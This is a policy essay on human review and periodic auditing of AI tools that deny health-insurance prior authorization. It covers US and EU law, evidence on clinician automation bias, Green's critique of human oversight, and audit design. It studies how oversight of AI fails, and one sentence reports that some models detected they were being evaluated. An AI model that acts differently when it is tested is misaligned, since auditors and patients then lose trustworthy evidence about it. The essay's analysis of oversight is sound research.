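In Medicaid managed care, where a state pays private plans to cover its enrollees, 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3) requires that any full or partial denial "be made by an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs. "Individual" most naturally means a human being, but the regulation does not mention software. CMS acknowledged in 2024 that plans might automate decisions and left the wording unchanged. No one MACPAC interviewed cited this regulation as clear federal guidance on automation.

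The gap is larger in fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays doctors and hospitals directly. Its prior authorization rules, in 42 CFR 440.230, do not require an expert to review denials, so this regulation would not stop a state from letting software issue a denial by itself. The fee-for-service programmes in MACPAC's interviews that use automation said that clinicians review adverse decisions anyway, but MACPAC could not tell whether this happens in every state.

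MACPAC's commissioners voted 17 to 0 in May for four recommendations, which they published in June:

1. CMS should issue guidance that the managed care rule requires a qualified person to review and authorise every medical-necessity denial, including those that software proposes.
2. CMS should amend the fee-for-service rule to require a qualified person to make such denials there too.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing oversight of managed care plans, such as external quality reviews and annual reports, to oversee automation.
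4. States should change their contracts with plans to require disclosure of automation, including how the plans test, evaluate and oversee it.

The first two recommendations would strengthen human review, but only the second would create a new duty, because MACPAC regards the first as a clarification of existing law. The other two would give states more information. Under the fourth, a state might learn that a plan never audits its tool, but the plan would not have to start doing so. MACPAC can only advise, so its recommendations bind no one until CMS or a state acts.

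A separate federal rule from 2024 shortens the deadline for standard decisions in Medicaid managed care from 14 days to 7. It also requires plans to give specific reasons for denials and to publish statistics on prior authorization. Fee-for-service Medicaid, which had no deadlines or reporting requirements, will now have both. These provisions take effect in 2026 and 2027 and do not cover prescription drugs. Federal law still does not require states to find out whether a Medicaid plan uses automation, so readers will not be able to tell from the statistics which denials involved it.

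### Employer plans

According to KFF, most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. In these plans, the employer pays claims out of its own funds and hires an insurer to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, exempts self-funded plans from most state insurance law and would probably override state laws on AI in their claims review.

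SB 1120 protects our stroke patient if he bought his policy himself in California. It probably does not protect him if his employer funds the plan and hires the same insurer to administer it, even if the same software and reviewers handle both plans.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when AI takes part. Employers also have a duty to act in their enrollees' interest and monitor their vendors, which one could read as requiring periodic review of an administrator's AI tool. But according to KFF, this duty has rarely been applied to health plans, and enrollees who sued employers over it have not succeeded. A patient in a self-funded plan can still appeal to an independent reviewer after a denial, because the Affordable Care Act gave that right to everyone with private coverage.

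### Guidance from the commissioners, and the threat of preemption

Many states without a specific statute have guidance instead. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI for all kinds of insurance. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin says existing law applies to decisions that AI makes or supports, and tells insurers to adopt written policies and controls. It also says regulators may request information about a tool's performance, validation, testing and ongoing audits. Insurers are therefore expected to review their tools periodically, but the bulletin leaves the details to each insurer.

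The NAIC is also piloting an evaluation tool to help regulators identify how insurers use AI and where it could go wrong. The tool could help a good deal in a state like Texas, which has given its commissioner the power to inspect but no method for doing so.

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo some of these protections. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 his administration urged Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states free to enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws. KFF wrote in May that it was an open question whether the federal government could preempt these state protections, and in June MACPAC reported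 that Congress had not legislated on automation in prior authorization. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama have all taken effect since KFF wrote.

If Congress preempted state AI laws, requirements for human review might be more likely to survive than requirements for periodic review. California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care is older than SB 1120 and applies whether or not an insurer uses software, so it looks like ordinary insurance law. The duty to review a tool's performance exists only because of AI. Much would depend on how Congress defined a state AI law.

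### What the rules leave undefined

The statutes and regulations above set maximum times for a decision but no minimum time for a clinician's review. A California insurer must decide within five business days, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. For requests sent electronically, Washington allows three days, or one if the case is urgent. These limits protect patients from delay, but they also put pressure on reviewers to hurry, and no rule offsets that pressure. Some states do require insurers to disclose information about the reviewer. A California insurer must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial, and a Washington insurer must disclose that person's credentials and specialty.

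The law is nearly as vague about what the reviewer has to read. California and Washington require her to consider the patient's history and circumstances, but neither requires her to read the whole chart or forbids her to rely on an AI-written summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary, and so misses the note about the stairs on page 40, could sincerely say that she considered our stroke patient's history. Indiana's law on downcoding does require a professional to review the medical record itself, but it protects the doctor's fee, not the patient's stay.

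The terms of periodic review are even vaguer. Maryland requires review at least quarterly, but most of the other states that require it specify only "periodically". The statutes in California, Maryland and Washington set no sample size and do not require the sample to include denials. They set no standard for judging whether a decision was correct, so an insurer may count one as correct because its own staff agreed with it. They also do not require an outside auditor, and Washington expressly assigns the review to the insurer. An insurer that had one employee look at twenty approvals every other year could claim to comply with California's law, and a regulator would find little in the text to prove otherwise.

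The laws don't set an error threshold either. California, Maryland and Washington all aim to "maximize" accuracy without requiring a particular figure or specifying which errors count. A tool that decides 90 percent of requests correctly may still be wrong in half of its denials, and none of the three laws specifies whether that is acceptable or what must happen if it isn't. A fixed threshold would have its own problems, since a reasonable error rate for wheelchair requests may be far too high for cancer drugs. But a legislature could at least require insurers to report wrongful denials separately.

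These three laws do not require insurers to publish the results of their reviews. Regulators may ask to see the results, but patients, doctors and researchers have no right to them under these provisions, so they may learn that a review took place without learning whether the tool passed.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also combines the two checks for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, hospitals and other organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the system while it is in use, and keep its logs. The supplier must also monitor the system after release. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

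The American laws are stricter than the EU's AI Act about the reviewer's licence, but the Act is stricter about the reviewer's authority. A licensed and clinically competent nurse still lacks the authority the Act requires if her employer expects her to end each stay near the predicted date. But the Act leaves most of the other gaps unfilled, and it doesn't set a minimum review time or an acceptable error rate.

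The Act may also not apply to coverage decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which concern who gets a policy and what it costs. The list also includes decisions by public authorities, or on their behalf, about eligibility for public benefits and services such as healthcare. A public health scheme that used AI to refuse a nursing stay might well fall under the second category, but a private insurer that did the same would not clearly fall under either.

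Dennstädt and colleagues write that the high-risk rules become enforceable in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses on this list, so an insurer should not rely on the original date.

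## What can a clinician who reviews each denial detect?

A clinician who reviews a proposed denial has one patient's file, the plan's criteria and the tool's proposal. She can find many of the tool's mistakes by comparing the three. But however carefully she reads, she will miss errors that are only visible across many files.

### Errors that show in one file

The simplest error is a fact the tool missed, like the note about the stairs on page 40 of the stroke patient's file. A tool can also miss a diagnosis, for instance if the patient's heart failure appears only in a scanned letter from his cardiologist. It can also misread a note. If the therapist wrote that he walks fifty metres with two people holding him, and the software recorded only that he walks fifty metres, a clinician who opens the chart can see that it contradicts the proposal.

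A tool can also get every fact right but apply the wrong criterion. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. An AI model gives a 52 percent probability that the cause is acid reflux and a 30 percent probability that it is one of three dangerous conditions, such as a torn aorta. The patient's doctor requests a scan to rule these out. Suppose the insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2 percent. Weighting the risk of each possible cause by its probability gives 5.57 percent, so the insurer should pay. But if the request carries the diagnosis code for reflux, a rule that uses only the code puts the risk at 0.1 percent and denies the scan. Another faulty rule might use all the probabilities but approve the scan only if a dangerous cause is more likely than not. That rule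 would also deny the scan, because the probability of a dangerous cause is only 30 percent.

A clinician who reads the doctor's notes could catch either mistake, because the notes would include his reason for wanting the scan. If she has only the code, she has no more information than the faulty rule used.

### Errors that no single file shows

Suppose the tool estimates the probability that each request is medically necessary and proposes denial below 0.3. If the vendor raises this threshold to 0.4, the clinician will get more proposed denials than usual, and the additional ones will mostly be borderline cases. She has always seen borderline cases, so she can't detect the change from any individual file. She can still decide each one correctly, and if she never made a mistake, the new threshold would only add to her workload. But if she misses some share of the wrong proposals, more wrong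 proposals will lead to more wrongful denials.

A higher error rate for one group of patients is just as hard to see. Suppose the tool wrongly proposes denial for 5 percent of patients who live with family and 15 percent of those who live alone. The clinician may correct the stroke patient's case without learning that it is part of a pattern. Finding the pattern takes many decisions on comparable cases. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) looked for bias this way by having OpenAI's GPT-4o simulate the insurer's decision on a standardized cancer case. A reviewer at an insurer sees one decision about each patient and cannot rerun the case with a different patient.

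The reviewing clinician may even adopt the tool's bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to a series of mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often if the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. The bias disappeared when the same algorithm flagged features of the case without recommending a response.

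The clinician also cannot see drift. If the model becomes slightly stricter each month, nothing in an October file shows how it would have treated the same patient in March. She might remember that similar requests used to be approved, but her own standard may have shifted along with the model's.

An unchanged model can also become less accurate when its patient population changes. Humpherys and Jones describe an imaging model developed at a site where 90 percent of breast lesions were probably benign and 10 percent were more suspicious. At a clinic where the split is 60 to 40, the model's unchanged output for one image implies a cancer risk of 2.5 percent. The correct figure for that clinic is 4.6 percent, but nothing in the output shows the discrepancy.

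Finally, the clinician never sees some cases, such as requests that software approves automatically. Software may also keep sending a doctor's office requests for more documents until the office gives up, or a nursing facility may learn that the plan usually stops paying around day 17 and send patients home without requesting more time. Patients in these last two situations never get a denial, so a rule that a clinician must review every denial does not help them.

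### Judging an answer without its reasons

The clinician can overrule the model without understanding it, because she needs only the patient's chart and the coverage criteria to decide whether he meets them.

People overseeing an AI system seem to judge the cases themselves by instinct. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked participants to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. The researchers treated this as a departure from the oversight role, since it saves no labour. For a proposed denial, though, the patient's protection comes from a second judgment of the whole case, which requires that labour.

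Insurance staff can make such judgments reliably, at least on tidy cases. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how well AI decides insurance claims, had four claims experts review about a tenth of its case families without seeing the reference answers. Their individual judgments matched the reference answers 94 percent of the time, and their decisions on whether to pay matched 97 percent. The experts had no software recommendation to sway them, and the cases were generated for the test, so reviewers would probably do worse on a real chart with missing pages.

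Knowing the model's reasons could still help her decide what to check. If one stated reason was that the patient's home had no obstacles, she would know to check for stairs. But explanations do not always help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. With explanations, their accuracy was 63.9 percent, not a statistically significant improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

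According to the same review, people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. This is a particular problem with forecasts, because nobody can check on day 14 whether the stroke patient will be ready to leave on day 17. The clinician can check whether he still needs daily therapy and whether his home is safe for him, which are the questions in the criteria. Her decision will be much better supported if she answers those questions and sets the forecast aside.

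### Why an AI-written summary weakens the check

A clinician can judge a denial independently of the tool only if she has information that didn't come from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists did no better on average when they received AI predictions, but improved when they received contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. A coverage reviewer's advantage over the tool is likewise that she can consider things it missed, and she loses most of that advantage if she reads only its summary.

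Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent when they were not. A coverage reviewer could easily make a similar mistake. She might read in a summary that a patient is progressing well, then see a recommendation to end his stay, and count the two as separate pieces of evidence even though the same software wrote both after overlooking the same page of his record.

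Clinicians can be good at correcting a machine's text. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But omissions are especially hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A doctor checking a note about her own patient can compare it with her memory of the visit, whereas an insurer's reviewer has usually never met the patient.

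Giving the clinician the summary first and the full chart afterwards may not solve this, because the summary could anchor her judgment, pulling it towards the first answer she sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Reading the chart first would avoid the problem, but TechSpot notes that the medical files insurers now summarise with AI can run to hundreds of pages, so the temptation to start with the summary is strong.

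Some evidence suggests, however, that doctors do not simply copy what AI gives them. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received AI-prepared material before seeing a patient. Researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the material, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But these doctors then examined the patient, which gave them an independent source of information. A coverage reviewer would have such a source only if she read the record or called the facility.

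### How many wrongful denials get through

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose a tool marks D = 1,500 requests a month for denial. A share e of these proposals is wrong, meaning that the patient meets the criteria. The reviewer overturns a share c of the wrong proposals, which we can call her catch rate, and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The number of wrongful denials that the plan issues each month is then

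D × e × (1 − c).

If e is 20 percent, the tool proposes 300 wrongful denials a month. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of them lets 30 through, while one who catches 20 percent lets 240 through. Both reviewers' employers could truthfully say that a clinician reviews every denial.

It would be natural to judge the reviewers by their override rate, the share of the tool's proposals that they reverse. This is easy to count, because the plan needs to know only what the tool proposed and what the reviewer decided. It equals

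e × c + (1 − e) × f.

The first term is the wrong proposals she catches, and the second is the right ones she overturns by mistake. Here is what the formula gives for four plans, each with 1,500 proposals a month:

| Plan | e | c | f | Override rate | Wrongful denials issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, weak review | 20% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% | 240 |
| Good tool, careful review | 4% | 90% | 2% | 5.5% | 6 |
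| Poor tool, random overrides | 20% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 283 |
| Poor tool, careful review | 20% | 90% | 2% | 19.6% | 30 |

The first two plans have almost the same override rate, but the first issues forty times as many wrongful denials. In the third, the reviewer reverses 84 denials a month at random without reading the files, and her override rate matches the weak reviewer's. The fourth plan has by far the highest override rate but issues an eighth as many wrongful denials as the first.

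A low override rate is therefore consistent with both an insurer's claim that its tool is accurate and a critic's claim that the insurer's clinicians are rubber-stamping. Tracking the rate over time may not settle the matter either. If the tool gets worse while reviewers, who have learned to trust it, read less carefully, a plan could move from the second row to the first with little change in its override rate.

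If someone also knows e, the override rate sets an upper limit on c. The reviewer cannot catch more wrong proposals than she overrides in total, so c is at most the override rate divided by e. In the first plan, her catch rate is therefore at most 28 percent. To estimate e, someone has to judge a sample of the tool's proposals independently, with the full record. An insurer could also measure c directly by planting test cases with known answers.

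### Experiments on automation bias

No insurer seems to have published how often its reviewers catch wrong denials, and the experiments on automation bias tested other people on tasks other than reviewing denials. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a strict measure of this bias, which counts only the cases in which someone made a correct judgment and then abandoned it after seeing wrong advice. Many experiments use looser measures that also count mistakes people would have made without the advice.

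*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all groups of radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent, and the very experienced 45.5 percent. If reviewers caught wrongful denials at these rates, between 164 and 241 of the 300 in the example above would still go out.

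Training in the use of AI might help clinicians detect its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

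| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which the second group also received sound advice. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group, it reached the right diagnosis in only about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. That is a serious loss of accuracy, though a much better catch rate than the mammogram readers had. At that rate, a reviewer would miss about 115 of the 300 wrongful denials.

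The trial shows that physicians do worse with bad AI advice than with good advice, but it had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. Other studies suggest that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

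Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted clinically significant errors in three. One group also saw two warning cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three other AI models. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

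The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also tested the two cues together, and one of them may account for most of the benefit. In coverage review, the traffic light would help only if the other models had better information than the first. If they all used a request that never mentioned the stairs, the light would probably be green, giving the reviewer another reason to sign the denial.

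An experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients comes closer to the reading and signing that reviewers do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises this 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care physicians checked drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. If reviewers caught one third of the 300 wrongful denials, the other 200 would go out.

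People also differ in how readily they defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong. The predicted probability of following that advice was 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

### How far the findings carry over to coverage review

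Insurance reviewers may do better than the physicians in these trials because they are doing their usual job and can compare the chart with written criteria, rather than having to come up with a diagnosis themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real work.

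The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to check the AI properly. If so, the encouraging findings may not apply to insurers, because a physician who has to clear a certain number of files a day may have little incentive to check, even if she is an expert doing her real job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an error if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. If a reviewer can confirm a denial with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the extra work gives her a reason to let errors stand, even if her employer never tells her to deny anything.

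The vignette exercise also allowed 75 minutes for six cases, or twelve and a half minutes each, far longer than some insurers' reviewers have reportedly spent. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research inconclusive on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The answer may not matter much for coverage review, though, because a reviewer without time to reach page 40 will miss the note about the stairs whether or not she trusts the software.

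Two other differences probably make coverage review harder. The physicians in the 2025 trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. A reviewer with a queue of proposed denials has seen the tool's answer before she opens the file. Errors were also common in the experiments, affecting half the vignettes and 30 percent of the later mammograms. If 4 percent of a tool's proposals are wrong, a reviewer will see about 24 correct ones for every mistake, and her attention may slip.

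Insurance reviewers are probably not immune to automation bias, but studies of mammograms or vignettes can't establish the share of errors they catch. Anything from a fifth to well over half would be compatible with these experiments. In January, a Stanford team quoted in Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* wrote that no studies had compared rates of denials or wrongful denials with and without AI.

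### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor of public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that requiring such oversight can do more harm than good (Green 2021). He argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong, so a high number of overrides doesn't prove that oversight works. Yet because a human is nominally in charge, agencies feel safe adopting faulty algorithms, and they and their vendors can blame the person who signed when something goes wrong.

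Mello (2024), in *Denial*, similarly observed that AI tools in health insurance can go wrong because humans "do not provide the expected bulwark against error". Green also noted that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. He made this point in a newspaper interview about Google's spam protection, summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

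Because of Green's second flaw, a weak reviewer can leave patients worse off than no reviewer would. In the first plan above, the reviewer catches only 20 percent of the wrong proposals, so 60 patients a month get care they would otherwise have lost, and the plan still issues 240 wrongful denials. Suppose the regulator accepted that tool's error rate of 20 percent because the reviewer was there, and would otherwise have insisted on 4 percent. Without her, the plan would then have issued only 60 wrongful denials a month.

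More generally, requiring a reviewer backfires if it leads the regulator to accept an error rate more than 1/(1 − c) times as high. With a catch rate of 20 percent, this happens if the error rate rises by more than a quarter. With a catch rate of 90 percent, the error rate would have to rise more than tenfold. Green's argument is therefore very strong against perfunctory review but rather weak against careful review, so its strength in practice depends largely on whether careful review is achievable.

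The best reply to Green is that clinicians can often check this kind of decision. Much of the evidence against human oversight concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a clinician can find out today whether a stroke patient can climb stairs. Green also concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk-scoring tool's errors, and that better designs may help.

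*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design and lists conditions for it to work. Overseers must know that they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and have the relevant information when they decide. Overruling the system must not hurt their careers, as it easily could if their employer judges them by how many cases they finish. An insurer could meet all these conditions, but it would have to accept slower reviews and probably more approvals.

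Much of Green's argument still holds under this reply, which defends review only under good conditions. A statute that merely requires a clinician to make the decision does not create those conditions. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed human oversight will work, and get public approval before they start. He does not propose removing the human. His procedure is for government, so it would fit Medicaid or traditional Medicare better than a private insurer. But a state insurance commissioner could also ask for evidence that oversight works. If a plan promises that a clinician will review every denial, the commissioner could ask what share of the incorrect denials the clinician catches.

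## What can a periodic audit of an opaque model detect?

An auditor can discover that a model's proposed denials are often wrong without knowing why the model proposed them. She compares the model's inputs with its outputs across many cases, and she can submit test cases of her own. This lets her detect recurring mistakes, higher error rates for some groups of patients, and changes over time, none of which a clinician can see from a single file. But she will miss any mistake that the people who judge her sample also make.

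The tool in the earlier example proposes 1,500 denials a month, 300 of them wrong. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a month and correctly approves the other 8,500.

### Fixing the version and drawing a sample

The auditor begins by recording which version of the model she is testing, the score below which it proposes denial, and the coverage criteria in force. Otherwise she may average the results of two different tools. Suppose the vendor replaces the model halfway through the quarter, and 10 percent of the old version's proposed denials are wrong, compared with 30 percent of the new version's. A sample from the whole quarter will give an error rate of about 20 percent, which is inaccurate for both versions.

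One insurer told NAIC that it continuously retrains its models to protect against drift. Each retraining produces a slightly different model, so the auditor has to save a copy of one version, test it, and then check how much later versions differ from it.

She then draws cases at random, including approvals. In the example, 20 percent of the proposed denials are wrong, but the tool proposes denial for only 3.4 percent of the patients who meet the criteria (300 out of 8,800), and it handles 97 percent of all requests correctly. An auditor who samples only denials can estimate the first figure but not the other two, and she cannot tell whether the tool approved other patients just like the ones it turned down.

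A simple random sample contains few denials. Out of 100 requests to this tool, only about 15 would be proposed denials. In Medicare Advantage, where plans approve more than 93 percent of requests, a sample of 100 would average fewer than seven denials. The auditor will do better to sample denials and approvals separately, perhaps 100 of each, and weight the results by how common each is.

The number of files she needs depends on how rare the errors are. If a share p of cases contain an error, a randomly chosen case is free of error with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all free of error with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

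1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an error rate of 2 percent and a sample of 100, this is 87 percent. Other combinations give:

| Files in the sample | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a tool makes errors in 2 percent of cases, an insurer that checks only 20 files will find no errors about two times out of three. A clean sample of 100 files is more reassuring, but a tool with a 3 percent error rate would still produce one about one time in twenty. These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error in the files she checks.

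Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* warns that audits get weaker as AI increases the volume of decisions. In its example, an insurer goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, and the share that people review falls from 10 percent to 5. But the number of files reviewed rises from 100 to 250, and that number matters far more than the share for detecting a recurring fault. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one error rises from 87 to 99 percent. The warning is more convincing as a concern about individual patients, because the number of decisions that nobody checks rises from 900 a week to 4,750.

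### Deciding what the right answers were

To count errors, the auditor needs a reference standard for each sampled case. Ideally, two or more clinicians who have the relevant expertise and don't work for the insurer would read the patient's complete record without knowing the tool's proposal or the insurer's decision. Federal inspectors re-examined Medicare Advantage denials from outside the plans, but an outside panel is expensive, and insurers often rely on a cheaper alternative.

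The easiest standard to apply is what the insurer's own staff did with the tool's output. One insurer told NAIC that it runs a daily automated audit of tools that classify and extract information. The audit counts an output as an error if an employee corrects it and as a success otherwise. Applied to proposed denials, this method would measure only the override rate. With the weak reviewer from the earlier example, who catches only 20 percent of the wrong proposals, the audit would miss 240 real errors a month. It would report 84 errors a month, but 24 of those would be correct proposals that she overturned by mistake.

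A separate panel is better, but it can still lean towards the tool's answer if it sees that answer first. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician judged an AI system's reviews of 277 patients' prescriptions. The system flagged all 206 patients who, according to the clinician, had a problem that needed action. But the clinician could see the system's output while judging, and the researchers concluded that this probably inflated the agreement. The system also identified the problems fully correctly in only 121 of those 206 patients. An auditor of coverage decisions could likewise find that a tool reached the right decision after misreading the file, which means it might decide other cases wrongly.

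Experts also disagree with each other. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked the grades that an automated scorer had given to AI models' answers about cancer care. They agreed with each other on 22 of the 25 items they both checked, or 88 percent, although with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 96 percent. If doctors disagree about one nursing stay in eight, an auditor who relies on a single doctor will record some errors that another doctor would not.

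The panel's own mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose the panel disagrees with the tool in 6 percent of cases and is wrong in 5 percent. If all the panel's mistakes fall on cases the tool got right, they account for five of the six points of disagreement, and the tool's true error rate is 1 percent. If they all fall on cases the tool also got wrong, the panel agrees with the tool there, so the audit misses those errors and the true rate is 11 percent. A larger sample does not narrow this range. The auditor can narrow it only by improving the panel or the information it receives.

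Getting complete information is often the harder part, because even an independent panel will miss a fact that the request left out. For our stroke patient, the panel would need his full chart or a call to the nursing facility.

Auditors of some other AI tools can avoid the problem by waiting for the outcome. One insurer told NAIC that it checks its predictions of who will go to hospital against who later goes. This rarely works for coverage decisions, because if a plan refuses to pay for a scan and the patient never has it, nobody learns what it would have shown. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of reliable right answers among the main barriers to checking whether an AI system still works. Right answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never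 become available.

### Comparing groups of patients

Once the auditor has a reference standard, she can compare error rates between groups. This takes far more cases than finding a single error. If the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases she needs in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent, she needs about 1,100 cases in each group. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes per file, judging all 2,200 would take more than 700 hours, or over four months of full-time work.

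An audit needs far fewer cases to find larger gaps. If the tool wrongly proposes denial for 5 percent of patients who live with family and 15 percent of those who live alone, about 140 cases in each group are enough to detect the difference. But the auditor has to think of comparing these two groups, and the files have to record who lives alone.

Data on race is often missing. Of the 84 insurers that answered NAIC's questions on testing, 32 said they use statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race. Several estimate it from a person's surname and address. This allows comparisons between groups when patients have not reported their race, but putting people in the wrong group tends to make a real difference between groups look smaller. One insurer uses an estimate only if its probability is at least 90 percent, which reduces these mistakes but leaves out people whose names and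 addresses are less typical of any one group.

### Running a file twice and changing one fact

A sample of past cases can show how often a tool is wrong, but it may not reveal what triggers the errors. The auditor can find out more by experimenting on a copy of the tool, without affecting anyone's coverage.

The simplest test is to submit the same file several times, since generative models can answer identical inputs differently, as Rao and colleagues point out. If a tool proposes denial in three out of ten runs on a file, two patients with that file have a 42 percent chance of getting different answers (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Ten runs would expose this inconsistency more than 97 percent of the time. Rarer lapses are harder to catch. If the tool proposes denial once in a hundred runs, all ten runs will agree about 90 percent of the time. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, because a tool can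 give the same wrong answer every time.

The auditor can also change one fact in a file and see whether the tool's prediction changes. For example, she could run the stroke patient's file as it stands, then replace "lives alone on the third floor" with "lives with his wife on the ground floor" and run it again. If the plan's criteria include safety at home and the tool still predicts day 17, she has good evidence that it doesn't use his living arrangements. This takes two runs, or a few more if the predictions vary, whereas a panel might read hundreds of files before noticing the pattern. She can run the same test on a fact that should make no difference, such as the patient's race.

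These tests depend on what the auditor thinks to try. A file with only 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible combinations, so she cannot test them all and could miss, for example, a tool that ignores stairs only when the patient is under 65. Changing a patient's stated race will not reveal bias that works through his postcode. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so files that look artificial may also mislead her. Real files with small changes are therefore safer than invented ones.

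### How much access the auditor needs

| Task | What she needs |
|---|---|
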